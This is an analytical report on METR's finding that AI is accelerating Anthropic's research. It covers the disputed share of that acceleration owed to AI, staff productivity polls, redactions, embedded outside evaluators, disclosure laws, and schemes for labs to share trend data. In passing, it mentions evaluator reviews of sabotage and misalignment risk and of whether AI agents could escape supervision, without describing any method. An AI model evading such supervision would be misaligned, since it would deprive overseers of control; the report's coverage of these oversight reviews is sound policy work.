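Based on public models alone, there was a good case that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic developed Mythos Preview. The scores of later internal models made a lasting change more plausible.

An invented example shows why a few additional models can make such a difference. An index rises by 10 points a year until October 2025. After that, either it keeps rising at the same pace but also jumps by 5 points in early 2026, or its pace doubles to 20 points a year with no jump. By April 2026 the index has risen 10 points in both cases, so testing the April model can't show which one happened. By October 2026 it has risen 15 points in the first case and 20 in the second. If the best October model is still internal, only someone with access to its score can tell which case is right.

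An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. An analyst measuring a trend has to date every model the same way. If staff always get models two months before the public, and the analyst uses release dates for the old models but the internal date for the newest one, the last interval comes out two months too short. A gain of 10 points that took 12 months then seems to have taken 10 months, and the pace looks 20% faster than it was.

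### How METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, not the output of a statistical model. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old one.

METR reached its judgement partly by elimination. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute, which showed that compute had not started growing faster. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI had become the main reason by October 2026. This distinction would make sense if better training methods had started the acceleration and better AI tools had then sustained it. METR's reasons for the distinction are redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right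 now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so the team skipped some experiments, but that it now tests many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Their disagreement is a reason to treat the 80% with caution because they know the work best, although each sees only part of it.

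AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

A process of elimination can rule out only the causes that someone has checked. METR ruled out training compute as a cause, but a lab also uses a lot of compute for experiments, and more of it would let researchers test more ideas even without help from AI.

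### Research compute and Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting the growth of research compute brings AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, both human and AI, and *R* is research compute. Neither is useful without the other, because labour produces the ideas and compute is needed to test them.

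Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. Tadepalli assumes that a sensible lab then increases its research compute, *R*, by the same factor. This follows from the formula if the price of compute stays the same. The value of an additional unit of research compute is proportional to (K/R)^0.55, so it rises as researchers become more productive and falls as the lab buys more compute. It returns to its original level when *R* has also grown *K*-fold. Progress then speeds up *K*-fold (K^0.55 × K^0.45), with labour contributing 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and research compute 45%.

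Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for other causes.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much additional research compute Anthropic actually used. It must be additional to the earlier trend, because growth at the old rate helps to explain the old pace but not the acceleration. If research compute grew by an additional factor of K^f, where *f* is 0 for no response and 1 for the full response that Tadepalli assumes, then

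AI's share of the joint effect = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × f)

The table gives the results for several values of *f*. The second column assumes that AI has tripled researchers' productivity.

| Response *f* | Additional research compute if *K* = 3 | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 71% | 57% |
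| 1 | 3× | 55% | 44% |

AI accounts for less than half of the whole acceleration only if *f* exceeds about 0.73. If productivity tripled, Anthropic would have needed about 2.2 times as much research compute as it would have had on its old trend.

This is possible given the public data, but not easy to believe. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But an average increase of fourfold a year does not show that growth has sped up. If total computation stayed on trend, research could have gained an additional factor of 2.2 only by taking computation from other uses. That would be impossible if research had already been using more than about 45% of the total.

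Serving customers probably also took a growing share of Anthropic's chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, much faster than the growth of its spending on computation. Anthropic could afford more chips, but its customers competed with its researchers for the ones it had.

Tadepalli accepts that the price of computation probably isn't constant, since a lab must either buy more chips or give up other uses for them. According to Barlark, AI's share of the joint effect reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. The formula then gives an *f* of about 0.3, and AI would still account for only 64% of the whole acceleration. If labour and research compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies, as some of the interviews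 suggest, AI's share of the joint effect would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

The estimate also depends on the weights given to labour and research compute. METR's figure would be nearly right if labour had a weight of 0.9 and research compute only 0.1. Tadepalli thinks this unlikely, because labs spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that they consider it at least as useful. On these assumptions, it is more plausible that AI accounts for between about half and two-thirds of the acceleration than for either 44% or 80%. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its research compute for each quarter since 2024.

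METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic buys additional research compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, the lab would not have had this reason to buy more, so both contributions would disappear. The whole 80% is therefore the right figure for estimating how fast Anthropic would progress without AI's help, even if Tadepalli is correct about the compute. The smaller share is the one to use when estimating the effect of limiting research compute, the policy Tadepalli's argument favours.

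### Staff estimates and measured outcomes

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than one would expect if it had doubled the pace of progress. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Individual staff can work 12 times faster while the company as a whole goes only twice as fast. If a project needs six days of staff work and four days of waiting for experiments, making the staff work 12 times faster cuts the total from ten days to four and a half, so the project is only 2.2 times as fast.

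Cotra works backwards from the company's pace to the personal speed-up it would require. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide the whole acceleration. Where methods used to account for a half to two-thirds of progress, they must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.
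2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of the desired gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to maintain it, so Cotra arrives at perhaps 10 times.

This is close to the 12-fold poll result, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. The second step assumes research compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic instead increased compute in proportion to productivity, as Tadepalli assumes, labour would have to speed up only 2 to 3 times at first, and a 12-fold speed-up would imply much faster progress than METR observed. Cotra also says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10.

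Earlier surveys produced lower numbers. The pseudonymous writer wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. A few very high answers pulled up the mean, so it depends heavily on who takes part. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

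It isn't clear what such an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which a fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An employee who gives the same answer could easily mean something looser, such as having written four times as much code or finished four times as many small tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

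In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. If 15 of 16 people answer "no" and one does not answer, the accurate summary is 15 "no" answers and one unknown. If that person stayed silent because the answer was "yes", counting it as a "no" hides the survey's only evidence against the conclusion.

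METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal long before automating it completely, so a survey about full automation uses the wrong threshold. METR recommended larger samples, different framing and finer answer options.

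Records of actual work avoid some of these problems but also need interpretation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase is longer code rather than more work done.

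An experiment can measure the gain more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

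Because the pilot assigned models at random, its result can't be explained by better researchers choosing better models, and it timed the work instead of relying on anyone's impression. But it compares two AI models with each other rather than work with and without AI, so its 1.8 can't be compared with the 12 in the poll. It also covers only one task, with a clear goal and a number to improve, which is the kind of work AI does best. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show how the gain changes over time, which is the information most needed to study trends. Labs could run it internally with unreleased models.

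### The public and private risk reports

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote for internal use. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than two times plausible.

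METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both are accurate, but they leave very different impressions. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, and errors in both directions are equally likely, there is a 46% chance that the true value exceeds two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower this chance, but not to a negligible level.

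The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already met it.

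A reader of the public report could not have found this out. The important figure was close to a limit, and Anthropic published only which side of the limit it thought the figure was on. That tells readers very little about a trend, because a lab that went from 1.2 to 1.97 in a year and a lab that stayed at 1.5 could both truthfully report "less than two" every time.

METR's earlier review did not go as far. The February risk report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic had good reason to leave that evidence out. In November, METR had seen both the public and private versions and could say where the public wording fell short, even though it could not publish the private text.

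### What readers can still check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These data would help most to separate the causes of progress. METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

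Readers can check the part of the case based on the capability index. METR's chart includes unreleased models with their dates, so anyone can fit other curves to it, leave out individual models or move the breakpoint. Readers can also compare Anthropic's scores for its released models with scores from independent testers. Agreement would be some reason to trust Anthropic's scores for the unreleased ones.

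The attribution to AI is much harder to check. Readers can test whether 80% is compatible with public figures on spending and staff, as Tadepalli did, but they cannot repeat METR's reasoning or find out whether METR gave the redacted evidence too much weight. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure. Giving a second team that access would be a better check than more explanation from METR.

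Redaction affected an earlier METR study much less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence to judge whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

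The two studies had similar terms but different questions. In one, METR needed information about an AI agent's behaviour and the company's safeguards to judge whether the agent could escape supervision. In the other, it was trying to explain why models were improving faster, so it needed the training results and efficiency estimates that a competitor would most want. An agreement that works well for a safety review can therefore leave large gaps in a study of progress.

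### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since given outside evaluators longer-term access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto the METR employees' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

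OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. METR accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates, but no payment, so at least its part of both arrangements does not depend on fees.

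Under a different arrangement at Anthropic, outside teams, including METR, studied how customers use Claude. The teams chose their own research questions and study designs, while Anthropic ran the analysis and reviewed the data. The teams received only summaries of groups of conversations, and the system dropped any group that was too small.

| Arrangement | Scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
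| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace and causes of AI progress | METR decides the conclusions; Anthropic can redact anything non-public |
| METR's study of four companies | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | METR decides the text; each company approves the release of its non-public evidence |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic's AI systems, with access to internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
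| Four organisations at OpenAI | A separate agreed scope for each | The evaluators publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Research on Claude usage data | Questions that the outside teams choose | Anthropic reviews the data before the teams receive them |

Letting a lab delay publication does much less damage to trend research than letting it redact. If OpenAI holds back a figure for six months, the record of past progress is complete six months later, whereas a redacted figure may never appear. For safety reviews, delay can do more damage than redaction, because a warning about a model may be useless once the company has replaced it.

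Trend research also needs the same measurement at regular intervals, preferably at more than one company. A safety reviewer can learn a lot from a single visit, but a trend researcher gets only one data point. METR's staff now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so METR is in a good position to apply one method to both. Whether it can depends on the scope agreed at OpenAI and on whether both companies let it publish the same figures. If one company redacts its research compute, METR can't publish the comparison, even though it has seen both numbers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

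Anthropic's plans come closest to what trend researchers need. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements it had begun to publish, including how it allocates computation. Researchers could use regular figures on computation to test Tadepalli's assumption, provided the figures separate experiments from final training runs and from serving customers. Anthropic would also need to reconstruct the figures for past years, because a series that starts in late 2026 has no baseline from before the acceleration.

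The usage data could provide an independent check on how much AI helps people outside the labs. Anthropic reports that in METR's part of that project, Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with the time developers needed. METR is now investigating whether the method can measure how much AI speeds up research. If it works, researchers could track the gain from month to month without asking people how much faster they feel. But correlation is not enough, because if Claude's estimates were always twice the true times, they would correlate perfectly with them and still greatly overstate the time saved.

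## Why labs withhold data, and how it could be shared

Labs have several reasons for keeping their training records private, and some apply only to certain data. A list of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work, but the yearly growth rate of compute efficiency would be much less useful to them. A data-sharing arrangement therefore needs to address only the objections to the data it would release.

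### Commercial secrecy

Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Suppose a lab discovers that an unusual kind of training data works very well. A chart with that data type in its title would reveal the discovery even if the lab blacked out every number, and competitors would not have to find it themselves.

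Numbers can help a competitor too. If a leading lab reported that 60% of its training computation went to reinforcement learning, other labs would learn where it expected its gains to come from. A lab that saw a competitor's model reach a much lower loss with the same amount of computation would know that a better training recipe existed and was worth looking for.

But analysts of trends rarely need the most sensitive part of a record:

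| Record | What a competitor would learn | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture, architecture and settings | How to copy the recipe | Very little, if the losses and computation are available |
| Failed experiments | Which ideas to skip | The number of attempts, their size and the share that succeeded |
| Computation for each stage of training | The lab's priorities | The growth of each stage from year to year |
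| Losses of small runs with old and new recipes | How good the new recipe is | The ratio of the computation they need for the same loss |
| Scores and internal dates of unreleased models | How far ahead the lab is | The scores and dates themselves |

Most entries in the right-hand column are ratios or counts. If a lab reported that it had used five times as much computation as last year and had used it four times as efficiently, an analyst could work out how much each contributed to progress. A competitor would learn how fast the lab was improving, but not how. Knowing the rate has some commercial value, though far less than knowing the methods.

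McCandlish's defence of the redactions is convincing for training recipes but much less so for rates of progress. METR's evidence included pretraining metrics, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Nathan Calvin as strongly suspecting, without inside information, that the unredacted assessment contained losses like those OpenAI published later in November. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. If Calvin was right, Anthropic withheld this kind of data on 5 November and was willing to release it within a month, once OpenAI had done so. Part of the disadvantage of disclosing is being the only company to do it, and labs could avoid that part by publishing on the same day.

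Readers would also have more reason to accept redactions if an outsider had judged whether they were necessary. Anthropic allowed this in March 2026, when METR (2026) read an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. Later agreements gave METR very different rights. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that October review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing. A standing rule would be better than new terms for every study. It could, for example, let the reviewer state whether each redaction hides a method or only a rate.

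### Security and theft

Training records are also worth stealing. Someone with a lab's complete logs could reproduce much of its research without obtaining a model. Each outsider with access to the logs is another person whose account or laptop a thief could target. A single organisation that held every lab's logs would be an even more attractive target.

This is a good reason to keep raw logs inside the lab, but not to withhold the figures that analysts derive from them. The parameters of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. The loss, training computation and internal release date of 13 models are only 39 numbers, and a security officer could read all of them before the lab shared them.

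A few numbers are sensitive in themselves. Computation broken down by site could show which data centres matter most, but analysts need only the company's total. A score on a hacking test could reveal a dangerous ability before there are defences against it. Leaving out such scores would make a capability index less complete, but a lab could release them after a delay.

### Antitrust

Competition law also restricts what rivals may do together, even when the data are harmless. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that saw each other's current progress could agree, openly or tacitly, not to hurry.

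Labs already face a lawsuit of this kind. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever the merits of the case, a company's lawyers will be more nervous about sharing loss figures to set common limits, as Pachocki proposes, than about sharing them only to measure progress.

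Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to allow labs to share data for measurement. When competitors exchange information, US courts consider what kind of information it is and how concentrated the market is before deciding whether the exchange is illegal. Under a policy that federal agencies published in 1996 and withdrew in 2023, they would not normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, no provider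 accounted for more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify a provider's own data from the results. The policy no longer protects anyone, but its conditions would suit a survey of AI labs well.

The objection is also much weaker when a lab publishes its own figures or gives them to an evaluator who doesn't pass them on to competitors. Anthropic's plan to share measurements with OpenAI needs more legal care than publishing its loss curve did.

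### Lawsuits and investors

A company's published figures can become evidence against it. If a lab reports that AI has doubled its pace of research and an accident follows, plaintiffs will ask why it did not slow down. Investors can also sue if a figure turns out to be misleading. That risk matters more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and its lawyers have reason to prefer vague statements to precise estimates.

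But vagueness also carries risks. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If a company publicly reported "less than two" when its private estimate was 1.97, an investor could object. That objection would be harder to make if the company had published the estimate with its range and method. Secrecy gives limited protection because courts can order companies to produce internal documents. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting METR's assessment at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

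Records of the past are safer to publish than forecasts. US securities law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies, but not those made in initial public offerings. A training loss measured last year is a past result, so the company only has to report it accurately.

A listed company must also follow Regulation FD, which prohibits it from giving important information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. The rule has an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential, so it should not prevent evaluators from seeing a lab's records. Figures that could move the share price should still reach everyone at once. Statistical agencies do this by announcing release dates in advance, which would also stop a lab from waiting to release figures until they look best.

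### The risk to staff

Often only the people who ran an experiment can explain why its records show a jump in loss or a gap in a series. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

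The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company needs rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them in a conversation that is otherwise part of the job. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

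Researchers who decline to talk could bias the evidence as well as reduce it. Suppose ten researchers think AI has made them 3 times as fast and ten others think 1.5 times. The average is 2.25. If half of the first group decline to talk because their answer might embarrass the company, the average of the remaining 15 falls to 2.0. More interviews would not correct the error as long as the same people stay silent.

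Labs could reduce the risk by giving staff a written list of subjects they may discuss, naming someone who can quickly approve anything else, and promising not to punish good-faith mistakes within those limits. Existing legal protection is narrow. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger, or a breach of that law, to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It usually would not protect someone who explains a loss curve to an outside evaluator, because they are reporting neither a danger nor a breach.

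### The cost of preparing records

Engineers keep logs for their own use. Over several years, a lab changes its tokenizer, its test sets and the way it counts computation, and people who understood the old files leave. Someone has to reconstruct what each number meant before outsiders can use it. If they make mistakes, outsiders may mistake a change in definition for a change in the trend.

Sharing data from old experiments takes real effort, but sharing the most important figures takes only a modest amount. METR's team spent only a little over half a person-year on its study of Anthropic. Anthropic's staff also spent time on it, but some data evidently need little preparation. For the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to research.

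A lab could start with its largest runs and record new runs in a fixed format. It could measure old base models by running them on today's test text instead of cleaning up their loss logs. OpenAI did this when it tested 13 models on the same code. The lab could add old experiments later or leave them out.

### What the rules require

Several laws already require labs to disclose information, but they were written to manage risk or protect copyright, so they cover little that would help measure progress.

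The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring documentation. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer of a general-purpose model must document its number of parameters, training methods, training data, computation, training time and evaluation results. The developer must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. An analyst with the full documentation could calculate how much training computation grew from one released model to the next. But the duties apply to models on the EU market, so they mostly don't cover unreleased models and failed experiments, and the law does not specifically require loss curves.

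The public gets only a summary of the training content. On the Commission's template, labs report the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Marin trained its newest model on 18 trillion tokens. A model trained on five times as many would be in the same band, so readers won't be able to tell from the summaries whether leading labs are using more text each year.

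California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets from the published documents, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. A similar redaction rule would work well for trend data.

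New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Its requirements are close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither state requires developers to publish a model's loss, its computation or the dates when staff got access to it.

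At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its approach as telling the companies to police themselves.

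| Rule | Data useful for trends | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation, parameters, training time and evaluation results for released models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | A summary of training content, with its size in broad bands |
| SB 53 | Some capability results in risk assessments, including assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
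| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
| White House Accord | Results of internal monitoring | Auditors and a committee of the company's board | Nothing that the accord requires |

The accord could still become useful, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman thinks discussing perplexity could further these goals. A common format for reporting loss would be a good start, though antitrust concerns are strongest when competitors meet.

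Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which Wan, Klyman and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators of openness, reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about subjects including training data and training computation. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall in the average does not show how much any one company's behaviour changed. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95. A large company can therefore meet nearly all of the indicators, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a lab competing to build the most capable model.

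### A series indexed to 100

A lab that wants to hide its actual loss can set its first value to 100 and publish the rest in proportion:

index at time *t* = 100 × L(t) / L(0)

In this invented example, two labs test a new base model every six months on their own text:

| Months since start | Loss at lab A | Loss at lab B | Index for both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.200 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 1.185 | 98.75 |
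| 12 | 0.78 | 1.170 | 97.50 |
| 18 | 0.77 | 1.155 | 96.25 |
| 24 | 0.73 | 1.095 | 91.25 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 1.035 | 86.25 |

The index doesn't show whether a lab's loss started at 0.80 or 1.20, but it does show that the loss began to fall four times as fast after month 18. The index falls by 1.25 points every six months until then and by 5 points every six months afterwards. Lab A's own figures give the same ratio, since its loss fell by 0.01 and then by 0.04 every six months. Dividing every loss by the same number changes all the slopes by the same factor, so the ratio between any two slopes stays the same.

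An index preserves the path of the loss within one family of models. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, that path matters most at first, even if nobody can compare the numbers across labs.

Effective compute can't be calculated from the index alone, because it depends on how far the loss is above its irreducible part. If that part is 0.50 for both labs and the exponent γ in the scaling law is 0.15, lab A's effective compute grew 21-fold over the 30 months and lab B's grew 6-fold, although their indices are identical. A lab could solve this by also publishing an index of effective compute, calculated with its own scaling law. It would have to describe how it fitted the law, because outsiders could not check the calculation.

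Indexing also stops hiding the true values if one of them leaks, because anyone can then work out the rest. Someone who learned that lab A's last loss was 0.69 could divide it by 0.8625 to get the starting value of 0.80. Indexing is also a poor way to publish shares, as OpenAI's 100-fold growth in the share of research compute used for internal AI coding showed.

### Delayed release

If a lab publishes complete figures after a fixed delay, analysts can eventually estimate everything, including the level of the loss and the split between efficiency and computation. The only drawback for them is the wait. The recipe loses its commercial value as it ages. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier models, a two-year-old recipe needs almost eight times as much computation as a current one to reach the same result.

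The delay has to be longer than the lab's lead over its competitors, because a company that is a year behind can still learn from a six-month-old record. But a long delay prevents outsiders from noticing an acceleration early. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the published series included nine months of data after that. With a one-year delay, outsiders would not have had the same evidence until November 2027.

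Labs could publish less sensitive figures sooner, releasing an index every quarter and the underlying values two years later. Analysts could then check whether the index had been accurate. The schedule must be fixed in advance, because a lab that can choose when to publish will be tempted to hold back awkward results until they no longer matter.

### Pooled figures

Several labs could give their figures to a third party that publishes only the average. METR has done something similar with risk assessments. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each company separately and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry, and METR's later Frontier Risk Report covered four companies.

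An average across labs would show whether the industry as a whole was speeding up, which is what most policymakers want to know, without requiring any company to reveal its position. But it could not show why the pace had changed. If three labs each gain 10 points a year on a capability index and one of them doubles its pace, the average rises to 13.3 points, the same as if all three became a third faster. The first pattern would suggest a discovery at one lab, while the second would suggest a common cause such as better chips. An average would also hide differences between labs that could help analysts separate the effects of staff, computation and AI.

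Pooling hides each lab's figure only if enough labs take part. With two labs, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The five AI developers that signed the White House Accord would just meet the old health-care standard of five contributors. Publishing their total computation might still break the 25% limit on any one contributor's share, because one or two companies could account for most of it. An unweighted average of their growth rates would stay within the limit, since each lab would have a weight of 20%.

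### Analysis inside the lab

In another design, the lab keeps its records and outsiders submit questions. The lab approves each question, an analyst or the lab's own staff run the calculation, and only the result leaves the lab. METR's study of Anthropic used a similar arrangement. This design allows almost any analysis that the raw data would, such as fitting a scaling law to small runs, estimating research compute for each quarter or checking whether teams that got a new model early ran more experiments.

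However, other researchers cannot repeat the work, and the lab can approve only the questions whose answers it likes. Publishing every question in advance, including those the lab refuses, would make this selection visible. Publishing the analyst's code would also make it visible, and outsiders could test the code on an open project's records, for which Marin's thousand small runs would be a good choice.

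The lab must also keep track of the answers it has already released. An analyst who gets the average computation of ten runs, and then of nine of them, can calculate the figure for the tenth. Statistical agencies guard against this by setting a minimum group size and checking new tables against old ones, and a lab could do the same.

### A trusted body that holds the data

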